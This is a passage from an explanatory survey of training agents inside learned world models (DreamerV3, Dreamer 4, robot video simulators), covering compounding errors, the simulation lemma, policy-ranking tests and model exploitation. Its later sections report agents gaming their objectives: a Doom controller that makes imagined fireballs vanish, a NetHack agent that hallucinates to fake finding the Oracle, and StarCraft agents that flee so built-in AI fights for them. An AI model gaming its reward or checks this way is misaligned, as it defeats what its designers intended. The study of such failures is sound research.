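Amigo and colleagues also generated the rollouts with their small latent model alone. The resulting policies failed all ten attempts on each of three physical tasks. A cube could appear from nowhere in the small model's rollouts. These failures are evidence that an inaccurate world model is useless for practice, but they don't cleanly test latent states against pixels, because the two models also had different architectures and, on two of the tasks, very different sizes.

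### DreamerV3 learns while it acts

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, in which the world model, critic and policy networks all learn while the agent is acting, rather than in long, separate rounds. The algorithm adds new steps to a memory of past experience and keeps drawing training examples from it. With one typical Atari setting, it makes one update for every 128 steps of the game.

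The world model has a recurrent memory that summarises the past. During real play, an encoder turns each image into a code, and a predictor predicts that code from the memory alone. During imagined play there is no image, so the model uses the predicted code instead. A decoder is trained to reconstruct the image from the memory and the code, so together they must carry information about it. Otherwise, the network could make its codes perfectly predictable by putting no information in them. To help prevent this, the algorithm also stops rewarding predictability once the mismatch between the predicted and actual codes falls below a small threshold.

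The policy learns by policy gradient from 16-step rollouts in the world model's latent space, which start from states in past experience. Because rewards can differ by orders of magnitude between games, the algorithm divides the advantages by the typical range of returns, unless that range is small. In the real environment, the agent samples each action from the policy without planning ahead.

Hafner and colleagues ran this agent on more than 150 tasks in eight domains with the same settings, and it generally matched or beat algorithms designed for each domain. On a set of tasks in 3D environments, it scored higher after 100 million steps than earlier agents had after a billion. The exceptions include a test limited to two hours of Atari play, where EfficientZero, which adds tree search, still had the highest score.

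The best-known result comes from Minecraft, a game in which a player must collect wood, stone and iron and craft a series of tools before mining a diamond. All ten training runs found diamonds within 100 million steps, about 1,400 hours of play, without any human data. Each run took nine days on one GPU. The agent received a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones along the way. The researchers also made crafting a single action and let blocks break faster, because the agent would otherwise have had to hold down a button for hundreds of steps. They estimated the chance of doing that with random actions at about 1 in 10⁵⁶⁰.

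DreamerV3 finds a diamond at some point in every training run, but *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that it succeeds only in occasional games, and suggests that DreamerV3's recurrent network may not remember enough.

DreamerV3 practises entirely in latent space, but most of what it learns comes from reconstructing pixels. In one ablation, blocking the image-reconstruction signal from shaping the latent codes reduced performance far more than blocking the reward and value signals.

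### Dreamer 4 learns from recorded human play

Dreamer 4 replaces the continuous loop with a single pass that uses a frozen world model. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*) trained it on 2,541 hours of Minecraft recorded by paid human players, including their mouse and keyboard actions. The agent never played the actual game during training.

The world model has two parts, with two billion parameters in total. A tokenizer compresses each video frame into a set of numbers, and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, predicts the numbers for the next frame from earlier frames and actions. Training runs in three phases:

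1. The tokenizer and the transformer learn from the recorded video.
2. The transformer gets additional inputs that name a task, such as "mine iron ore", and learns to predict the players' actions and the rewards. This produces a policy that imitates people. The rest of the network can't read the task inputs, so the task can influence the predicted future only through the actions.
3. The policy practises in imagined rollouts that begin from recorded moments. The transformer stays fixed, and only small networks for the policy and the critic change.

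In the second phase, half the training sequences came from stretches in which a player completed one of the tasks. The researchers did not train the video predictions on that half, because training on records of success can make a model predict success too often.

The third phase combines imitation with policy gradients. It looks only at whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, and minimises

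½ · mean₋[ln π_φ(a|s)] − ½ · mean₊[ln π_φ(a|s)] + 0.3 · KL(π_φ ‖ π_human)

where mean₊ averages over the better actions and mean₋ over the worse ones. The last term measures how far the policy has moved from the one that imitates people. It keeps the agent close to behaviour on which the world model has data. *WMPO* removes this kind of term to encourage new behaviour, but it also fine-tunes its world model on the policy's own attempts.

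The table shows how often each agent obtained an item, as a percentage of 1,000 one-hour games. VPT is an earlier OpenAI agent that imitates players from 270,000 hours of online video. The next two columns also show imitation agents, one built on Gemma 3, a Google model that takes in images and text, and the other on Dreamer 4's world model. The last column shows the Dreamer 4 agent after the imagined practice.

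| Item | VPT | Gemma 3, imitation | World model, imitation | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone, but it did so in only seven of 1,000 games. Imagined practice made almost no difference to the early items, which the imitation agent already obtained nearly every time. But imagined practice raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes.

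A large part of the improvement came before any imagined practice. An imitation agent trained from scratch made an iron pickaxe in 0.6% of games, against 16.9% for the one built on the world model. The comparison is not entirely even, because the world model had learned from all the recordings and the agent trained from scratch had learned only from the relevant stretches. Still, learning to predict video evidently helped the network choose actions.

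During the test, the agent also followed a fixed list of prompts that gave it the order of the tasks, from mining logs and crafting planks up to getting the diamond. Dreamer 4's results aren't directly comparable with DreamerV3's because Dreamer 4 saw only the screen and had to craft with an ordinary mouse and keyboard, while DreamerV3 had simplified crafting and a readout of its inventory.

Other experiments tested the world model itself. A person playing inside it could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, compared with 5 in the best rival model. The world model needed recorded actions for only a small share of the video. With 100 hours of them, its image accuracy improved by 85% as much as it did with the full set.

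Changes to the training method and the architecture made the model faster. The starting design used 64 denoising passes per frame and ran at 0.8 frames a second on one GPU. Cutting the passes to four made it 11 times faster but almost tripled its error on a standard video measure, from 306 to 875. Training the network to take large denoising steps brought the error down to 329, and further changes reduced it to 57, with the model running at 21 frames a second. The model's memory still covers less than ten seconds of play, and items in the inventory sometimes change for no reason. Hafner and colleagues suggest adding a small amount of corrective data from the game as one next step.

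### Robots after Dreamer 4

In 2026, Amigo and colleagues applied Dreamer 4's type of world model to physical robots. They trained one model on 12 hours of data from a four-legged robot and another on 20.9 hours from a humanoid. For a simpler task, pushing a T-shaped block into position with an arm, they used a small diffusion model. Unlike Dreamer 4's policy, theirs learned from scratch, without first imitating people.

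In ten attempts per task, the policies trained with the small model's derivatives pushed the block into place nine times, pushed a cube into a goal nine times and lifted a box eight times. Policies trained in the same world models with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, succeeded one, four and one times, even though PPO had at least six times as many imagined steps. These results support using derivatives when each imagined frame takes a lot of compute. The advantage over imitation is less certain, since a policy that copied human demonstrations lifted the box seven times out of ten.

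The researchers also improved the humanoid's world model in rounds, sending policies back to the physical robot seven times to collect data on the model's errors. World-VLA-Loop, another recent system, likewise feeds the updated policy's attempts back into its world model.

### Searching at the moment of decision

An agent can also use a world model to choose its next action instead of to train a policy in advance. The best-known example is DeepMind's MuZero, which plays board games and Atari. Before each move, it searches through sequences of actions in its learned model, which predicts only the quantities relevant to planning, according to the survey by Zidan and colleagues. MuZero combines the two approaches, since it also trains its policy to imitate the results of the search. Search can adapt to a situation that the policy has never practised, but the agent has to run a new search at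 every step. WebDreamer, a web agent that *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) re-implemented, simulates three futures for each of three candidate actions and scores every future ten times, so it makes 90 judgements to choose one action. Amigo and colleagues tried planning with their video model on the four-legged robot. Even with a single denoising pass per prediction, they needed at least 16 top-end GPUs to keep up with the robot in real time, whereas a trained policy needs only one pass through a small network.

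## How agents come to exploit a world model's errors

In model exploitation, a policy gains return in the world model through the model's errors, while losing return in the real environment. Suppose a robot is rewarded for putting a mug on a shelf, and a certain sweep of its gripper makes the world model generate the mug there. Training will reinforce the sweep, even though the real mug stays on the counter. In experiments by Amigo and colleagues, a humanoid robot's policy learned a movement that made an imagined box jump into its hand.

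According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), the phrase caught on only after 2018, but the problem is much older. Roboticists have long seen controllers work in simulation but fail on hardware. The Lucas critique in economics describes a related problem, in which rules derived from an estimated model of the economy can fail because people adapt to the rules.

Three causes, which often occur together, lead agents to exploit a world model's errors. Small errors compound when the world model uses its own predictions as input. Distribution shift occurs when the policy reaches situations that the training data didn't cover. These two causes produce errors in either direction, so they could just as easily make a policy look worse than it is. The third cause, selection, biases the errors in the policy's favour because the training algorithm reinforces whatever behaviour the world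 model overrates.

### Compounding errors

To imagine 50 steps, a world model f needs a recorded state only at the start. After that, like GameNGen during play, it works from its own previous output:

ŝ_{t+3} = f(f(f(s_t, a_t), a_{t+1}), a_{t+2})

*Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) separates two sources of error in a chain of predictions. The model is imperfect, and from the second step on, its input is also wrong because that input is its own previous prediction. The input may even be an impossible state, such as a mug halfway through a shelf, and training on real transitions doesn't prepare the model for that.

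Suppose a prediction from a correct state is off by at most ε, and the world model magnifies a difference between two inputs by at most a factor L, known as its Lipschitz constant. The error e then obeys e_{t+1} ≤ L·e_t + ε. After H steps it is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

If each prediction misplaces the mug by up to 1 millimetre and L is 1.1, the limit on the error is 36 millimetres after 16 steps and more than a metre after 50. If L is 0.9, the error never exceeds 10 millimetres. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out, long rollouts are dangerous when the dynamics don't bring nearby states closer together. They are therefore safer for a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl, where all the nearby paths end in the same place, than for a pole balanced on a cart.

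*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how error grows with rollout length in video world models of the LIBERO robot benchmark. The paper's own model had an LPIPS error of 0.047 on 128-frame rollouts and 0.091 on 512-frame rollouts, while Cosmos-Predict2 had errors of 0.164 and 0.315. Both models had about twice the error on rollouts four times as long, which is far from exponential growth. But LPIPS measures appearance, and a gap of a few pixels between finger and handle can determine whether a grasp succeeds.

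In an example from the same paper, the world model simulated a failed attempt from the beginning and showed it succeeding. When the rollout instead began near the decisive moment, so that the model didn't have to predict everything leading up to it, the model correctly showed the failure.

*Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* proposes a model that takes a whole sequence of actions and directly predicts the state they lead to, so it never uses its own predictions as input. Such a model is suited to evaluating a fixed plan, but it is harder to use with a policy that needs the result of one action before choosing the next.

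### A policy that leaves its data behind

Compounding would occur even if the policy never changed. Training changes the policy, and that creates a separate problem.

In the earlier example, the robot reached from the left 999 times in 1,000. The world model put 1% of its probability on wrong outcomes when the robot reached from the left and 50% when it reached from the right, so its average error over the log was just over 1%. Suppose the policy now learns to reach from the right half the time because doing so scores well in training. The world model's average error rises to 25.5%, although its weights have not changed. A test on held-out data from the old log would still give about 1%.

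This kind of error can appear in a single step, so short rollouts alone don't remove it. It also makes compounding errors worse, because each poor prediction becomes the input for the next. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* notes that in imagined practice, unlike training on a fixed set of generated videos, errors build up along the trajectories the current policy chooses.

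### Selecting what the model overrates

Even if a world model's estimates are right on average, the policy with the highest estimate is likely to be overestimated. Suppose 100 policies would each earn a return of 0.5 in the kitchen, and the errors in the world model's estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 100 estimates will be, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations, or 0.25, too high. The expected overestimate is about 0.15 with 10 policies and about 0.39 with 10,000, so the more policies are searched, the further the chosen policy's actual return tends to fall below its estimate.

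Choosing the policy with the highest estimate does no harm in this example, because the policies are equally good. If one of the 100 would instead earn 0.6, its estimate would average 0.6, while the highest estimate among the other 99 would average about 0.75. The better policy would have the highest estimate only about 8% of the time.

Running more rollouts wouldn't average out the world model's error about a given policy, because that error is the same every time. It differs in this way from the random reward noise that Timor and colleagues studied.

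Unlike in this lottery, a policy in actual training changes in small steps, and neighbouring policies tend to share the same errors, so 10,000 updates don't amount to 10,000 independent draws. But the updates aren't random either. If the world model's error grows as the gripper moves further from the handle, the algorithm can follow that slope and find a more overrated policy with each update.

*DreamTrue* provides a measurement of the errors that selection has to work with. In *DreamTrue* (2026), four VLA policies supplied 240 sequences of actions for three two-armed tasks, and world models generated a video of each. People judged whether the videos showed success, and a hand-written simulator provided the true outcomes. For the baseline world model, the line of best fit was

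imagined success rate = 0.919 × true success rate + 0.087

On this line, a policy that always fails would appear to succeed 8.7% of the time, while one that always succeeds would get almost exactly the right score. The excess came from videos in which the robot missed its grasp but completed the task anyway. These policies had not trained in the world model, so the errors were present before training could select for them. A policy trained in the world model would be rewarded for some of its missed grasps. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes how hallucinated frames bias the reward, which makes the policy's updates unstable.

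### The Doom agent that put out fireballs

The best-known example comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's single-pass experiment. In their version of Doom, the agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. It earns 1 point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100, and the task counts as solved at an average score of 750. They recorded 10,000 games played by a random policy and trained a world model on them to predict a compressed version of the next frame and whether the agent would die. They then trained a controller entirely inside the world model.

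In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from firing at all during some rollouts. If a fireball began to form, the agent moved in a way that made it disappear. This was possible only in the world model, which approximated the actual game and didn't even track how many monsters there were.

The controller had just 1,088 weights. An evolutionary algorithm trained it by trying variations and comparing their total scores, without using the world model's derivatives. So exploitation required neither a large policy nor gradients. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller also had access to the world model's hidden state, the memory from which the model generates the next frame. This is like letting a player read the game engine's internal memory, and it helped the controller find movements that steered the model into error.

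One remedy is to make the imagined game less predictable. The world model's output is a mixture of several bell curves, which can represent different events, such as a monster firing or holding still. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses among them. At a low temperature, the model nearly always generates the most likely event. At a high temperature, fireballs swerve unpredictably, and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. Tricks that depend on a precise reaction from the world model then no longer work reliably.

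The researchers trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in the actual game. The table gives the average number of steps each controller survived and how much that number varied between games.

| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
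| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature, 0.10, the controller scored almost perfectly in the world model and slightly worse than random play in the actual game. The imagined monsters never fire at this temperature, whatever the agent does, so almost any policy survives and the controller has no reason to learn to dodge. This makes the result a poor example of an agent exploiting its world model's errors. The vanishing fireballs are a better example, because the controller had to find the movements that made them vanish.

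At a temperature of 1.15, the imagined game was harder than the actual one, and the agent did better in the actual game. At 1.30, the world model was so erratic that the agent learned less, although its results varied less from game to game.

The imagined scores fall steadily as the temperature rises, so relying on them alone would have led the researchers to pick the worst setting. Only the scores from the actual game show that 1.15 is the best. The remedy therefore requires some access to the real environment, and the evidence for it here comes from one simple game. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), the conference version of the paper, suggests that agents' ability to exploit a model's errors may explain why many earlier researchers learned models of an environment but did not fully replace the environment with them.

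Agents exploit hand-written simulators too. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such cases, describes an experiment in which agents played hide-and-seek in a physics engine. The engine let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so the seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. A programmer can find and change the rule that allowed this, but the rule that let the Doom agent put out fireballs is harder to fix because it is spread across the weights of a neural network.

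### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how wrong a world model can be about the value of a policy. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest error in the expected reward, and let δ be the largest total-variation error in the transitions. This is the share of probability that the world model puts on the wrong next states, in whichever state and action it is most wrong. For every policy, the true value V and the value V̂ in the world model then satisfy

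|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γδ/(1−γ)²

The first term is the same limit on reward errors that Timor and colleagues give, and it grows with the effective horizon. Transition errors can happen at any step, and each can spoil the rewards of all later steps, so their effect grows with the square of the horizon.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this limit is much too high when γ is close to 1. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every step on which it holds a mug. In the world model it never loses its grip, and in the kitchen it drops the mug with a probability of 1% on each step and can't pick it up again. The usual proof adds the 1% at every step, as if the robot could go on dropping the same mug. In fact, the chance that it still has the mug after t steps is 0.99^t, which is about 37% after 100 steps. By keeping track of the probability on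 which the two models still agree, Lobel and Parr obtain

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−δ))

They prove that no lower limit is possible, and the mug is a case that reaches it. With no reward error and δ = 0.01, the limits are as follows:

| Discount factor | Largest possible return | Original limit | Limit of Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |

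At γ = 0.99, the original limit permits almost any error. Even under the better limit, a world model that is 99% right about every transition can value a policy at 100 when its true value is 50.

The lemma limits how much one policy's value can differ between two models, but an agent chooses among policies. If that limit is B, the world model may underrate the best policy by up to B and overrate another by up to B. An agent that picks the policy with the highest imagined value can therefore lose up to 2B compared with the best policy. At γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the loss is at most 1.65 out of 10.

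Both versions describe the worst case. They require δ to bound the model's error in every state and for every action, but training reduces only the average error over the log. If the robot has never reached from the right, that average may be tiny while δ is close to 1, and then the lemma guarantees almost nothing.

### Why some pair of policies is nearly always misranked

An agent can tolerate wrong values if the world model still puts the policies in the right order. If every imagined return were exactly twice the true one, training would still lead to the best policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines exploitation by order. Let J_T(π) be the average return of policy π under the transition model T. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ in the available set such that

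J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

If T is the kitchen and T′ is the world model, the policy π earns more reward than π′ in the kitchen but less in the world model, even though the reward function is the same in both.

A less accurate model can still rank policies in the same order. In one of the paper's examples, a second model of a three-state environment mixes every transition with 30% pure chance. Its predictions are much less accurate, but the ranking stays the same across a family of policies with one adjustable setting.

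The main theorem shows that such luck doesn't extend to large sets of policies. It assumes finitely many states, all reachable, and a finite number of actions, at least two. Each model must rank some policies above others, and the two models' rankings of all policies must not be identical. The set of policies must also contain an open set, meaning that some policy stays in the set under any sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. Under these conditions, the two models always order at least one pair of policies in the set differently.

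The proof treats each policy as a point in a space and compares the directions in which the two models' returns rise most steeply. If the directions differ at some point, some small step from there raises the return in one model and lowers it in the other, so the policies before and after the step are a misranked pair. Otherwise, the directions agree throughout the open set. Because the return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, agreement in a small region forces the same order everywhere, which contradicts the assumption that the models rank policies differently.

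The result also holds when the agent is restricted to the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best one, or to policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state. However, if every policy in the set is within 0.1 of the best return in the real environment, choosing the wrong one lowers the return there by at most 0.1.

The theorem doesn't apply to a finite list of policies, because such a list contains no open set. The paper gives an example with three policies: one earns a reward in every state, one in only some states and one in none. Every transition model ranks these three in the same order. The paper doesn't determine which finite lists are safe in general. The policies that a policy network can represent may also contain no open set, because a network with far fewer weights than there are possible camera images can't adjust its behaviour for each image independently.

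### The safe horizon

Many misranked pairs will be harmless because the two policies are nearly equal. The paper therefore adds a tolerance ε. Two models are ε-exploitable if one prefers π to π′ by more than ε and the other prefers π′ to π by more than ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, this can't happen as long as the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is no longer than the safe horizon

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

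The derivation uses the tight simulation lemma. If the two models disagree by more than ε in each direction, their errors on the two policies total more than 2ε. Each error is at most B, so B must exceed ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for the horizon gives the formula.

With a tolerance of 1 and a total-variation error of 0.01, the calculation is

H = [2 + √(0 + 4/0.01)] / 2 = (2 + 20)/2 = 11

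At a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. A world model that is at most 1% wrong about any transition is therefore safe, in this sense, for an effective horizon of 11 steps. A horizon of 100 steps, roughly ten times as long, requires an error of at most 1/99², or about 0.0001, which is roughly a hundred times smaller.

The requirement is this steep partly because the tolerance is held at 1. The largest possible return equals the horizon, so a tolerance of 1 is about 9% of that return at a horizon of 11 but 1% at a horizon of 100. If the tolerance stays at one eleventh of the largest return, the formula allows an error of about 0.001 at a horizon of 100, roughly ten times what it allows with a tolerance of 1.

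The limit is tight, meaning that for any longer horizon, there are two models with this error that misrank a pair by more than the tolerance. A particular world model may not do so. DreamerV3 uses γ = 0.997, an effective horizon of about 333 steps. At a tolerance of 1, the formula would require an error below 0.00001 in every state, which is implausible for a learned model of Minecraft. DreamerV3 still found diamonds, helped by short rollouts, a critic and a constant supply of fresh data.

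### From a misranked pair to a failed policy

The theorem shows that a misranked pair exists, but not that training will find one. The pair may consist of two poor policies that the algorithm never tries, or of two good ones that barely differ. The results also cover only decision processes with finitely many states and actions, in which the policy has access to the full state. The paper leaves continuous movements and partial views, such as a robot's camera images, to future work.

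Experiments differ on how often training ends in exploitation. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns for an agent learning to swing up a two-jointed pendulum, using three training runs with ten test episodes each. The differences were small, so the agent was probably not exploiting its world model. The paper attributes this to the agent planning only a short way ahead and replanning at every step. This was a single task with an accurate world model, but it shows that an agent can optimise against an imperfect model without being badly misled.

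Longer tasks seem to be harder. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, *WMPO*, which trains the policy in a frozen world model, raised the average success rate of a weakly trained VLA policy on LIBERO from 40.5% to 50.9%, but the rate on long tasks stayed at 13.8%. *WoVR* reached 35.8% on the long tasks with the same number of real attempts. It started some rollouts near the decisive moments, but it also used a larger video model and updated it with data from the improved policy, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of compounding errors.

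### Exploitation and reward hacking

Reward hacking means that an agent earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that had to find a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeons of the game NetHack. The reward function checked only for the Oracle's symbol next to the agent, and the agent met this condition without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which made its character hallucinate, and monsters then changed their appearance at random until one looked like the Oracle. The agent was scored as successful in 40% of games, far more than earlier agents.

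In the NetHack case, the game worked correctly and the reward was flawed. In model exploitation, the reward may be correct while the model's predictions are wrong. When run in the real game, the NetHack agent keeps collecting its reward, whereas a Doom agent that relies on a model error to make fireballs vanish soon dies.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* relates model exploitation to reward hacking mathematically, using an existing definition of reward hacking that has the same form as its own definition of exploitation. Two reward functions R and R′ are hackable if, in the same environment, R ranks policy π above policy π′ and R′ ranks π′ above π.

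Any case of exploitation can be turned into a case of hacking. Let F_π(s, a) be the discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s in the real environment. The return is then the sum of F_π(s, a)·R(s, a) over all states and actions. Take a pair in which π is really better but the world model prefers π′, and define a new reward

R′(s, a) = F_π′(s, a) − F_π(s, a)

R′ rewards the agent for doing whatever π′ does more often than π. Under R′, π′ has a higher return than π, and the difference is the sum of the squared differences in their counts, which is always positive. So R′ reverses the true order without any error in the transitions. The construction reproduces only that one mistaken comparison, and it doesn't mean that the original reward was faulty.

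Some reward hacking can't be reproduced by an error in the transition model. Suppose the designers want a robot to press a green button, and each press should earn 1 point, whatever the state. By mistake, the reward function gives the point for pressing a red button instead. A policy that always presses red then gets the highest reward, though it is the worst by the designers' standard. If the reward function were correct, no transition error could make this policy score higher than one that always presses green. The reward depends only on the button, so each policy's return is the same under every transition model.

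The two problems also differ in how far they can be avoided. For a finite list of policies, under mild conditions, there is always a substitute reward that is informative, ranks the policies somewhat differently from the true reward, and never reverses a comparison. It can do this by treating some policies as equal. The paper shows that the same conditions do not guarantee a comparable substitute for the transition model. One reason is that the return is a weighted sum of the rewards, while changing one transition probability alters how often the agent reaches many other states.

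Whether a case counts as exploiting a flawed environment or as reward hacking can depend on where engineers make the repair. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that were meant to learn combat in StarCraft II but instead learned to run out of the area in which they had control. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought well. The researchers changed the environment so that the built-in AI no longer stepped in. Dharna and colleagues therefore count the case as exploiting a flawed environment, but say they would have called it reward hacking if the fix had been a penalty.

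Robot training in generated video can suffer from both reward model errors and world model errors, and a better reward model would fix only the reward errors. It would no longer score a mug near the shelf as a success. But if the world model showed the mug on the shelf after a grasp that would fail in reality, even a perfect reward model would score the video as a success.

Human feedback can make exploitation worse if people are asked the wrong question. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze in which one imagined trajectory reaches the goal in seven steps and another gets there in three by passing through a wall. A person asked which trajectory is better at the task may choose the shortcut, and the policy then receives more reward for walking through walls. The same person would reject the shortcut if asked which trajectory is more realistic.

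*RENEW* uses comparative judgements of realism to train the world model itself. It concentrates these comparisons where the model is most uncertain, because agents tend to exploit errors where data are sparse. Pessimistic methods penalise the agent in the same places. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 targeted comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while comparisons spread evenly over the maze raised it to 93.2%. The labels came from a program that knew the true transitions, so people would probably supply noisier ones. Each comparison also provides little information. Without targeting, a world model trained from scratch needed about a million comparisons to match or beat one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions.

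## Testing a world model and limiting the agent's trust in it

Before training a policy in a world model, researchers need to know whether the model is good enough. They can hold back part of the log and measure how well the model predicts it. This requires no extra robot time, but accurate predictions are weak evidence that a policy trained in the model will do well.

### Accurate predictions and poor control

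Researchers usually train a world model to assign high probability to the logged transitions, then use it to find actions with a high reward. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named the gap between these two goals objective mismatch. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a small image-prediction network that may use its limited capacity on the background, because predicting background pixels well reduces the average error more reliably than predicting small moving objects well. In the kitchen, such a model could draw the wall perfectly but misplace the handle of the mug.

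Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 world models of a pole balanced on a cart and 2,400 of a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah. They compared the reward a planner earned when it used each model to choose actions with the likelihood the model gave to three sets of test data. The planner tended to earn more with models that gave a higher likelihood to data from expert behaviour. There was no clear trend for data spread over the whole range of states, which is understandable because a controller gains nothing from accuracy in states it never visits.

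They also searched for changes to the last layer of a pole-balancing model, about 1% of its weights, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The changes they found cut the reward from 176 to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce exactly this model, but a test of likelihood would have ranked it above the original.

Lambert and colleagues proposed giving more weight in training to transitions near the best trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best trajectory in advance. Three years later, Wei, Lambert and colleagues surveyed other remedies in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and still considered the best way to learn a model an open question.

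Measures of video quality have the same weakness, and they don't track human judgement closely. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), people judged whether generated robot videos looked the same as the recordings. Three standard measures of image similarity, including LPIPS, had correlations of only about 0.4 with these judgements. Hou and colleagues point out that even a plausible video of the future is of limited value for control if it is inconsistent with what the robot did.

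### Does the model rank policies correctly?

Training can succeed even if the world model estimates the policies' values wrongly, as long as it ranks the policies correctly. A more relevant test is therefore to run several policies in both the world model and the real environment and compare the two rankings. In the world model, the policies have to choose their actions based on the generated frames, as they would in training, because replaying recorded actions would hide any mistakes that those frames cause the policies to make.

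Researchers commonly report two numbers. One is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real success rates, which is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, even if every prediction is too low. The other is the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV:

MMRV = (1/n) Σ_i max_j |R_i − R_j| · m_ij

where R_i is the real success rate of policy i, and m_ij is 1 if the world model puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies succeed 20%, 50% and 60% of the time in the kitchen, and 10%, 40% and 30% of the time in the world model. The last two are in the wrong order and really differ by 0.1, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.07. The correlation is 0.84. Confusing two policies that are nearly equal adds little to the MMRV, which makes sense because choosing the wrong one does little harm.

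Quevedo and colleagues built a system, now known as WorldGym, for such tests. They trained one video model on recordings from nine kinds of robot and on attempts in the simulated LIBERO benchmark, some of them by OpenVLA, a VLA policy. They then ran OpenVLA in the video model, used GPT-4o to judge success, and compared the results with those from LIBERO itself. They also tested versions of OpenVLA with random noise added to the actions.

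| Policy | Tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| OpenVLA | Object | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA | Long | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| With noise of 0.1 | All | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| With noise of 0.2 | All | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| With noise of 0.5 | All | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The world model underrated the policy that had supplied some of its training data and greatly overrated noisy versions of that policy. GPT-4o rarely mistook failures for successes in recordings with known outcomes, so the overestimates probably came from the generated videos. Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the system preserves rankings, because it put both the four groups of tasks and the three noisy policies in the right order.

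Averaged over the four groups, the original policy succeeded about 67% of the time in LIBERO and 42% in the world model. The version with the least noise succeeded 9% of the time in LIBERO and 50% in the world model. Its higher score in the world model could be due to chance, since the standard errors on the noisy policies were about 0.15. But the original policy's lead of almost 60 percentage points in LIBERO did not appear in the world model, so an agent training there would have had little reason to avoid the noisy behaviour.

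Ordering tasks by difficulty is also different from ranking policies. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) describes a rerun of WorldGym with three policies on 17 tasks, inside five world models. One measure is the correlation over all 51 policy-task pairs. A world model could score well on it just by making hard tasks look hard, even if its results don't show which policy is better at any of them.

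### Gemini robots in a Veo simulator

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, published by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team in December 2025, describes a larger test. The team fine-tuned Veo 2, a general video generator, to predict what four cameras would see after a given sequence of robot poses. They compared eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People scored the generated eight-second videos. The study included more than 1,600 trials on physical robots.

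On familiar kinds of scene, the simulator ranked the policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly and linearly with the real ones. But the predicted rates were consistently too low, so they would have misled anyone relying on them to decide whether a policy was ready for use.

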